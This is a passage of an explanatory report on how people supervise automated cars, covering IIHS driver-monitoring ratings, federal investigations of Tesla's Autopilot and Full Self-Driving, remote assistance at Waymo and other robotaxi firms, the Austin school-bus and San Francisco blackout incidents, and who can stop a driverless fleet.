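The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. It wanted systems to monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate warnings quickly, slow the car if the driver didn't respond, and lock out drivers who ignored the warnings. It rated 11 of the 14 systems it tested "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and two "marginal". Only the Lexus system reached "acceptable", and none earned the top grade of "good". The grades reflect how well each system was designed to keep drivers involved and don't measure how often it crashed.

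An IIHS study later that year followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles with the system on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 3 miles. They typically responded within about 3 seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and fewer warnings escalated after the first week.

As drivers learned how the system worked, they did more other things and looked away more often around the time of the warnings. A nudge of the steering wheel was enough to register as a response, so they could go back to what they were doing. The study is small and covers one car whose warnings relied on steering torque, so it provides little evidence about how people adapt to a good driver-monitoring camera. It does show why a count of answered warnings is poor evidence of attention. A better measure would be whether drivers notice an unexpected hazard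 when no warning has just prompted them to look up.

### Tesla's Autopilot, from investigation to verdict

The most prominent dispute over driver supervision involves Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steered within a lane and controlled speed. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating why Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. It analysed 467 crashes in detail. In 211 of them, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part.

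In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had seen further crashes in updated cars, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part.

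The regulator concluded from 467 crashes that Autopilot's controls were too weak for the trust that the product encouraged. It could have blamed the drivers, since Tesla tells owners in its manuals to stay attentive. But the regulator's conclusion fits the evidence better, because hundreds of drivers made much the same mistake, which suggests that the car's design makes it more likely.

A Florida jury also divided responsibility between the driver and the company. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed McGee and said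 it would appeal.

In Tesla's favour, McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury still accepted that Tesla had contributed, after hearing arguments that its marketing encouraged too much trust and that the company let people use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for.

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The NTSB found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as reported in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* and Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). Law360's headline identifies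 the system as Autopilot, but Campbell's identifies it as Full Self-Driving.

In this case, the first account suggested that the machine was at fault, but the recorded data implicated the driver. Blame can also shift from driver to machine, so investigators need the pedal and steering records before they decide who was in control. Those records can't show why he pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake, a known error in ordinary cars too.

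### What Full Self-Driving asks of its owners

Tesla's more capable product, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States, handles city streets as well as highways. Despite the words "Full Self-Driving", it is a Level 2 system, so the owner must watch throughout the drive. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* notes that a law California passed in 2022 effectively barred Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving.

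Tesla sells the product in Europe and China as Tesla Assisted Driving, a much more accurate name. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026), drivers in China must also keep their hands on the wheel. American owners generally don't have to, as long as the cabin camera detects that they are watching the road.

Tesla counted 1.74 million paying customers for Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year earlier, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

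Tesla has relaxed some of its driver monitoring. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on traffic, although nearly every American state bans texting at the wheel. Version 15 brought two changes in November 2026, according to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The camera can now monitor more people who wear hats or sunglasses, which is a clear improvement. But monitoring is less strict in the "higher speed driver profiles", the settings for people who want the car to drive faster. Those drivers have less time to react, so the case for watching them closely is, if anything, stronger.

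The same notes claim a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions", the occasions when a driver has to step in to prevent something serious. Tesla measured this itself, and the notes give no starting rate. Suppose an owner previously faced 100 such moments a year and missed 1% of them, so one went wrong. After the improvement she faces four. If she has become so used to good driving that she misses a quarter of them, one still goes wrong. These figures are invented, and she might well stay more alert than that, but they show why a company can't work out the benefit of better software without also measuring how the driver's attention changes.

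### Is supervised driving seven times safer?

Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that miles driven with supervised Full Self-Driving were "seven times safer" than miles in "a purely manually driven car". If the comparison were fair, it would be a strong reply to everything above. Imperfect supervision might not matter much if a person using the software still crashed far less often than a person driving without it.

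The main objection to comparing crash rates with and without the system is that owners choose when to use it. They may turn it off in heavy snow or at an awkward junction, and any crash there would count against manual driving. The cars and drivers in the two groups may also differ. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, found that much of Autopilot's apparent advantage in Tesla's earlier figures disappeared once he adjusted for the type of road and the driver's age. A fair comparison needs those adjustments and the same definition of a crash for both groups.

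Even if Musk's figure is right, it applies to software with a person watching. In the same remarks, he said that owners would soon be able to fall asleep and wake up at their destination. The record of supervised cars can't support that prediction, because it leaves out every crash that an owner prevented by taking over. Tesla would need to publish how often owners intervene, and how many of those interventions avoided a collision, before anyone could estimate how often the cars would crash unsupervised.

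### The open investigations

Federal investigators have been examining the mistakes Tesla's FSD makes and whether it warns drivers in time. NHTSA opened one investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it has enough evidence to suspect a defect. The agency saw evidence that the software could fail to detect poor visibility, or warn drivers too late to help. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the investigation covers more than 3.2 million cars.

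A driver supervising the system in fog can see that visibility is bad, but she can't see what the car's cameras are missing. If the car doesn't warn her, she may reasonably assume they are working well enough.

NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It covers 2.88 million cars, largely the same ones. At the start, NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light. An attentive owner could have prevented some of these by braking, but there is very little time to react when a car slows for a light and then sets off again.

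In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in federal filings (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). The filings report that Autopilot or FSD was engaged, which doesn't establish that the system caused the crash or was still in control at impact. Redactions make it hard for outsiders to find out more. Land Line counted 55 documents on the public page for the visibility investigation, and nearly all were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Outsiders can't tell whether the software or the driver's supervision failed without knowing the car's speed, the warnings it gave and the driver's last actions.

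### Owners, safety drivers and Tesla's monitors

Paid safety drivers should be better supervisors than owners, who can start using Full Self-Driving as soon as they buy it. Uber gave its operators at least three weeks of training, including practice with dummies that crossed in front of the car. Operators had to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and they could be fired for using a phone.

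The Tempe crash shows that training and rules aren't enough by themselves. No system in Vasquez's car reacted when she looked away, so in that respect she had less supervision than a Tesla owner has today. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Those changes made Uber less dependent on any one person's concentration, but each mile cost much more.

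Employees can become complacent too. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, once let staff use an early highway system on their commutes. They knew that the system was experimental and that a camera was filming them, yet the footage showed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company then gave up on cars that needed a person to take over at short notice.

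It is hard to say whether today's trained safety drivers supervise better than ordinary owners. Their employers have hours of video from inside the cars. A useful study would compare how often each group looks away on the same roads and how quickly each responds to the same hazard. It would also have to account for shift length, since a safety driver may watch for hours while an owner drives for 20 minutes.

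When Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, an employee usually sat in the front passenger seat. This employee, whom Tesla called a safety monitor, could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals, and had much less control than Vasquez did. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla put the employee in the driver's seat. In January 2026, it began offering some Austin rides without an employee aboard.

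A stop button helps with some problems but is nearly useless for others. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. It estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars and lists three videos as evidence, with no crashes or injuries. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency was still reviewing the claim in October. If the claim is true, a monitor in the passenger seat with only a stop button would have to notice the sign and the car's speed, then decide whether to halt the car in the road outside a school, while a person with pedals could slow down.

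The fleet also includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. Even an attentive passenger could not take over the driving.

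## What do remote staff control in a driverless car?

A robotaxi sometimes stops because its software can't work out what to do next. If nobody inside can drive, the company relies on staff who may be in another state or country. Most of these workers can only give the software information or suggest a path, but Tesla's can also drive the car at low speed.

### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

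In remote monitoring, a worker watches data from a vehicle, such as its camera images or the state of its doors, without affecting how it moves. In remote assistance, the worker answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software keeps steering and braking. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes and accelerates.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by what the vehicle's software does with the worker's input, since the equipment on the worker's desk doesn't show which is happening. It divides driving into three stages. In the "sense" stage, the software identifies nearby objects and predicts where they will go. In the "plan" stage, it chooses an action, such as waiting or overtaking, and works out a path and a speed. In the "act" stage, it controls the steering,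 throttle and brakes. A worker is assisting if their input enters at the "sense" or "plan" stage, and driving if it goes straight to the "act" stage.

A remote worker with a steering wheel and pedals may be driving a car or only assisting it, depending on how the car uses her inputs. Suppose a car stops because its software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and she responds by driving straight over the shadow on her screen. She is driving the car if her pedal controls its throttle, but she is assisting it if the software uses her input only as evidence that the road is clear and then plans its own way forward.

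*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists four kinds of remote assistance, which vary in how much the worker helps. The worker can correct what the software perceives, help it choose a path, place points for it to drive through, or set out a complete trajectory. In all four, the software still operates the controls.

Hans and Walter think remote driving is better than remote assistance for complicated situations such as roadworks. An assistant can help only once the car has stopped, which may hold up traffic. A remote driver could sometimes take over before the car stops, and could drive it for several miles where the lane markings are missing, which an assistant can't do. But remote driving needs a fast, steady connection throughout, while assistance can cope with a poor one. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, and the paper compares the methods by reasoning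 about a highway truck route, without a road trial, but having to stop first is still a real limitation of assistance.

### One request from start to finish

When a robotaxi reaches a junction where the traffic light is dark, its software normally treats the junction as a four-way stop. In some cases, the software isn't confident enough to go, so the car waits and sends a question to a remote agent over the mobile network. According to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, the agent gets live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the car's sensors detect.

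The agent looks at the scene and answers, or marks a path if the car needs one. Software at the agent's end may process this input, for example by joining separate points into a line. The car's software then has to check the answer against what its sensors detect, because the scene may have changed while the agent was thinking. If the software accepts the answer, it plans the movement and drives through the junction. If it doesn't, the car can keep waiting or send another request.

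Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents respond to requests from the software and don't continuously watch a car or group of cars. One agent can therefore help many cars, but she hasn't seen what led up to each request, so she depends on the recorded footage and the wording of the request.

Some agents have a larger role after a crash. In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Waymo's Event Response Team in the United States handles such incidents, and only its members can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

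### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff intervene.

Hubbard's figures for Waymo in California, about 4 assisted stops for every 100 rides, suggest that most rides there finish without a long stop that needs remote help. But the state defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes. If Hubbard's figures use this definition, they leave out every question that an agent answered quickly, and probably most questions are answered quickly.

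Waymo was the only company with agents abroad. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in US road law, Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. Markey's office considers a foreign licence an inadequate substitute because road rules differ. That concern is reasonable because an agent may have to interpret an unfamiliar sign or signal. But getting an American licence doesn't require judging a street from camera footage either, so testing agents on the questions that cars send would be more useful.

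The companies also reported their latency, the time information takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. A dash in the table means Markey's office gives no figure. The last column shows how far a car at 25 mph would travel during the longest delay listed.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 milliseconds | – | 1.7 metres |
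| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 milliseconds | – | 2.8 metres |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 5.6 metres |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – | 2.2 metres |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds | 3.7 metres |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | – | 3.4 metres |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | – |

These distances matter most for remote driving. The driver sees each hazard late, and her command then takes time to reach the car. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 25 mph would travel 5.6 metres before it began to brake, even if she reacted instantly. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

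Latency is a weaker objection to assisting a car that has already stopped. If an agent takes 10 seconds to study the scene and answer, working from the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds. A cyclist could cross the car's path during those 10 seconds, so the car must check the road again before moving, wherever the agent is, and the extra 0.2 seconds makes little difference to that risk.

A lost connection is more serious. Several companies told Markey that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition if they can't communicate with an agent in time. His office replies that this assumes the car can get off the road without help. The office also notes, in Motional's case, that acceptable latency may depend on whether somebody in the car can take over. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reported in December 2026 that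 Motional has since removed its safety drivers from robotaxis in Las Vegas, so those cars no longer have that protection.

Tesla was the exception on remote driving. It wrote in its letter that remote staff may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" after trying everything else, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph, according to TechSpot. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the cap removes much of the danger from latency, but a worker who misses a child beside the bumper could still do serious harm. Tesla refused to disclose its latency, so outsiders can't calculate how far its cars would travel before responding to a command.

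### The school bus in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said that even if an agent's information was out of date, its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo made the weaker claim that its system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate".

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo in Austin, Texas, followed a remote agent's wrong answer on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to approach from the opposite direction. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside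 it.

The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus while the Waymo waited for a reply. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

Waymo's software had correctly stopped the car before it received help. If the agent had never replied, the car would probably have stayed there until the bus left or its signals stopped. But the agent replied incorrectly, the software didn't reject the answer, and the car passed the bus illegally.

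The NTSB hasn't explained the agent's answer. Agents may find it hard to see small lights in camera footage, or the agent may have answered carelessly. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American licence, but this is unlikely because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's exception for foreign licences applies to staff abroad. The office also asks whether high latency gave the agent outdated information. That is unlikely too, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved, so a picture that was a fraction of a second old would probably have shown them.

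The office's other question, why the car followed unsafe guidance, is more important. A car can check some advice well. If a remote agent draws a path through a parked van, the sensors detect the van and the software can refuse. But the software requested help with the bus because it could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for overruling the agent's answer. Shi and colleagues warn that an agent can even cause a car to ignore an object it has already detected, which could weaken the car's ability to avoid a collision.

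Better wording might have helped. The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the agent's "No" didn't show which one she was denying. A wrong "no" can send the car towards children crossing the road, whereas a wrong "yes" only makes it wait for a minute. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, though this would mean more work for its staff.

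One incident shows that the companies' assurance doesn't always hold, but not how often Waymo's software follows bad advice. The companies could test this in simulation by deliberately giving the software bad advice and counting how often it rejects it. They would need to report the results separately for factual answers and suggested paths, because software that rejects every path through a parked van may still accept a wrong answer about a bus.

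The NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March 2026. The agency had opened its investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency has also been examining a similar event in Austin on 25 March. Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in December 2025, and federal regulators have since begun asking whether that recall worked, according to Chen (2026), *NTSB investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. But better detection software can't prevent an error like the one on 12 January if the car still defers to the remote agent.

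### How many cars can one agent help?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough agents depends on how often the cars need help.

The number of agents busy at once is the number of cars multiplied by the time an answer takes, divided by the time between one car's requests. Waymo hasn't published either time, so the 30-second answer time and the request rates in the table are assumptions.

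| Each car sends a request every | Requests an hour from 3,000 cars | Agents busy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1,500 | About 13 |
| 30 minutes | 6,000 | 50 |
| 21 minutes | About 8,500 | About 70 |
| 5 minutes | 36,000 | 300 |

Waymo has plenty of spare staff if each car requests help every two hours, but it needs more than four times as many agents as it has if each car does so every five minutes. The real capacity is a little lower than the table implies, because the 70 agents include the Event Response Team and requests arrive at uneven intervals. But some of the 3,000 cars will be parked or charging, which reduces the number of requests.

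Waits grow quickly when there are too few agents. Suppose every car can drive for five minutes after each answer before it needs another. Seventy agents can give 140 answers a minute, so each of the 3,000 cars gets one about every 21 minutes and stands still for 16 of them. At any moment, about 2,300 cars are waiting, many of them in traffic.

Ordinarily, many cars are unlikely to need help at the same time, because most of the problems that confuse them are unrelated. A badly marked lane closure in Phoenix doesn't make one more likely in Atlanta, so requests from different cars roughly even out, and a company can manage with far fewer agents than cars. When a single event confuses hundreds of cars at once, there are too few agents to respond, and a company that bases its staffing on an average day has little warning of this.

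Waymo's fleet has also grown, to 4,000 cars in 15 American cities by December 2026, according to The Straits Times. With the same 70 agents, each would have about 57 cars. That would be fine if the software had become proportionately less likely to need help, but the companies refused to give Markey the request rates that would show whether it has.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the day. Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator the following account.

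| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Traffic lights begin to fail, and Waymos get through the junctions without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the return of its cars |
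| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of one blackout, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. During the blackout, the cars sent more requests than the agents could answer promptly, and some cars stood at junctions that were already congested.

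This is plausible. If all 829 cars had been driving at once, 70 agents had been on duty, and each car had made a 30-second request every six minutes, every agent would have been busy, with nobody left to help Waymos in other cities. The company reported the number of cars, but the time per request, the number of agents that day and the request rate are assumptions.

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve them after the others. This is consistent with what SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026, which was at least 63 manual retrievals. SFCTA also said that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since only 829 cars were there.

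Waymo says the 1,593 stops include some caused by congestion, other people's erratic driving and routine conditions such as a crowded merge, not only failures at dark traffic lights. Each stop lasted two minutes or more, so the cars stood for at least 53 hours in total. The true figure is probably much higher, but Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

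SFCTA reports that at least three of the stopped cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency workers, one of which was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that emergency workers moved by hand and says it can't speculate about those workers' experience. At an earlier conference, its representative had acknowledged "a small number of instances" of obstruction, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

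Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure". The timeline mostly supports him. Traffic lights had been failing for five hours before requests surged, and Waymo took nearly another hour to suspend service. The cars had been coping until the surge, but Waymo had hundreds of them in the blackout and could have planned for them all needing help. A month earlier, Waymo had announced that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance against industry best practice, but passing that audit evidently didn't establish that the service could handle a surge.

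More agents might not have cleared the streets quickly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. If car A is waiting behind car B and an agent helps A first, A still can't move. Someone has to see the whole street and decide which car should move first, which is difficult when each car sends its own request and each agent sees only one car's problem.

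Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send to agents. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without an agent's help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, which should help Waymo act sooner. These changes should shorten the queue, but they also remove a human check at junctions where the software used to be uncertain. Whether this is safe depends on how often agents used to prevent mistakes, which Waymo hasn't published. The blackout setting also wouldn't help if an earthquake or a large fire made the software uncertain for some other reason.

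Tesla cited the blackout in a filing to California's regulator as evidence that its own remote staff, all in the United States, are more reliable than Waymo's. The blackout doesn't show this, because Waymo's agents received more requests than they could answer, regardless of where they worked. Tesla's filing also said that its service used human drivers in the cars. That is a much better argument for Tesla's arrangement at the time, because a driver can take a car through a dark junction without calling anyone.

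### Are remote assistants drivers?

Waymo says its agents give "advice, not control". They don't steer, brake or follow a car along its route, and the software can use or reject their advice. In the terms Shi and colleagues propose, this is remote assistance, because the agent contributes to the "sense" or "plan" stage and the software does the rest.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the agents still share the driving role. Working out the colour of a traffic light is part of driving, so an agent who tells the car that the light is green has done part of the driving. Waymo calls the agent's answer "just one additional input", but Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many to a modern car's computer. He suggests that a Waymo could count as a Level 2 vehicle for the few tens of seconds that a help request lasts, then return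 to Level 4.

The SAE's standard includes recognising objects and events in the driving task, which supports Koopman's view. But it defines remote assistance separately, as information or advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue when it meets a situation it can't manage. That definition fits what Waymo's agents do.

Calling the car Level 2 would create a different misunderstanding, by implying that someone is supervising it when nobody is. A Level 2 driver watches the road continuously and can brake immediately. Waymo's agent joins to answer one question, has no brake pedal and may be helping another car before this one has crossed the junction. Shi and colleagues think continuous monitoring is necessary in one case, when an assistant sends a car beyond the conditions it was designed for. The software can't reliably avoid collisions there, so the assistant takes on much more of a driver's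 job.

Koopman is right about the agent's influence, though. In Austin, the agent didn't operate the steering or brakes, but her one-word answer determined whether the car passed the bus. "Advice" accurately describes how the answer reached the car but understates its effect. When the software requests an answer because it can't resolve a situation, and then follows that answer, the agent has made the decision. This doesn't settle whether she also has a driver's legal duties.

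Changing Lanes, a newsletter, argues that remote assistance is neither new nor especially interesting, and that Waymo's acknowledgement of agents in the Philippines was not a scandal. The newsletter is right that needing occasional help doesn't make a robotaxi a fraud. A car that stops and requests help may well be safer than one that continues without it. But companies should still give the public evidence that the help works. Koopman says the real issue is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. To judge that, a regulator would need to know how many requests the cars send, how long they wait for answers and how often those answers are wrong.

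## Who can stop or correct a driverless fleet?

Remote agents help one car at a time, usually only after its software has requested help. They can do little about a mistake that the software hasn't detected, or one that hundreds of cars are making at once. Other people then have to step in, such as a firefighter who stands in front of the car or a state official who can suspend the company's permit.

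### Who holds each power

| Intervention | Who can do it | Usual speed | Reach | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to a car, block it or drive it away | Police and firefighters | Seconds to many minutes | One car | How to make the car respond, or how to contact the company |
| Send instructions to a car | The company's remote staff | Seconds to minutes | One car | What is happening around it |
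| Close an area or a type of road | The company | Hours to a day | Every car that would go there | Where the hazard is |
| Pause the service | The company | Minutes to hours | A city or the whole fleet | Whether the problem affects many cars |
| Change the software, with a recall | The company, or NHTSA if it orders a recall | Weeks to months | Every car with that software | What caused the mistake |
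| Restrict or suspend a permit | A state regulator, such as California's DMV | Days to weeks | The company's driverless cars in that state | Whether the service is unsafe |

People at the scene usually know the most about a hazard but have the least control over the fleet. An officer can see that a street is closed but can't turn back the other robotaxis heading for it. The company can redirect them all once it knows about the closure. A regulator can overrule the company but learns what happened mainly from the company, the police and the public.

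Closing an area to driverless cars depends heavily on knowing where the hazards are, as Waymo's experience with floods shows. A map can keep cars away from a street that often floods, but not from one that nobody expected to flood. As an interim remedy for a recall, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had the changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports.

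Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update their software without taking them to a dealer, so a recall is mainly a formal report to NHTSA that describes a safety defect and its remedy. The report can come after the repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, every affected car had new software for handling school buses by 17 November 2025, but the company decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The filing still commits the company to a public account of what went wrong and gives NHTSA a remedy to check later.

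### Police and firefighters at the scene

Police officers can overrule a traffic light with a wave, and human drivers know to obey. A robotaxi has to recognise the officer, interpret the gesture and change its plan. If it doesn't, the officer may have to phone the company or get in and move the car by hand. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that emergency workers often have only seconds to decide, so these extra steps can be harmful.

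On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using their cars to slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An officer swerved in front of it to slow it, according to Potter. Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech*, citing a local television station, reports that the police later said they had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Blocking the car worked, but it put the officer at risk and did not slow any other Waymo approaching the traffic break.

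Even a car that recognizes a gesture may not follow it for long enough. In another case, a Waymo stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand, then lost sight of the officer and had a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which paraphrases the recall filing, dates the crash to 8 May. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished updating its software for this problem on 6 November. If the May date is right, the correction took six months to reach the whole fleet.

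One possible solution is to give officers a control that halts any nearby robotaxi, which would have helped on Interstate 280. But many complaints from emergency workers are about cars that have already stopped, and the workers need a quick way to get those cars moving.

### When a stopped car is the hazard

A stationary car can't run into anyone, so if a sensor fails on a quiet street, pulling over and waiting is probably best. But this only works if everyone else can get around the car, which may not be possible on a narrow street or at an emergency.

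Tandon and colleagues list 11 incidents from news reports, public hearings and city documents. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. During a storm in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers moved it.

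These incidents also show that pausing a whole fleet can turn one problem into hundreds of obstructions if every car stops where it is. It is better for the company to stop new bookings and send the cars somewhere they can park, as Waymo tried to do during the San Francisco blackout. That only works if the cars can still drive safely. If the company has found a fault in how they steer or brake, leaving them where they are may be safer.

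Stopping is more dangerous on a freeway because the traffic behind is moving fast, and waiting for an agent's advice isn't a good alternative. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, says in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that latency becomes a big issue at 70 mph. The time the agent needs to think is probably a bigger issue, because a car at that speed travels over 300 metres in 10 seconds. The software therefore has to handle most freeway hazards without help.

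The 11 incidents can't show how often stopping goes wrong. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and public bodies report such events inconsistently. One incident involves a food delivery robot, and several others involve cars that should have stopped or stayed still, such as one that drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. The incidents are good evidence that a car can stop when it should move or move when it should stop, but they don't show that robotaxis should stop less often.

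### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

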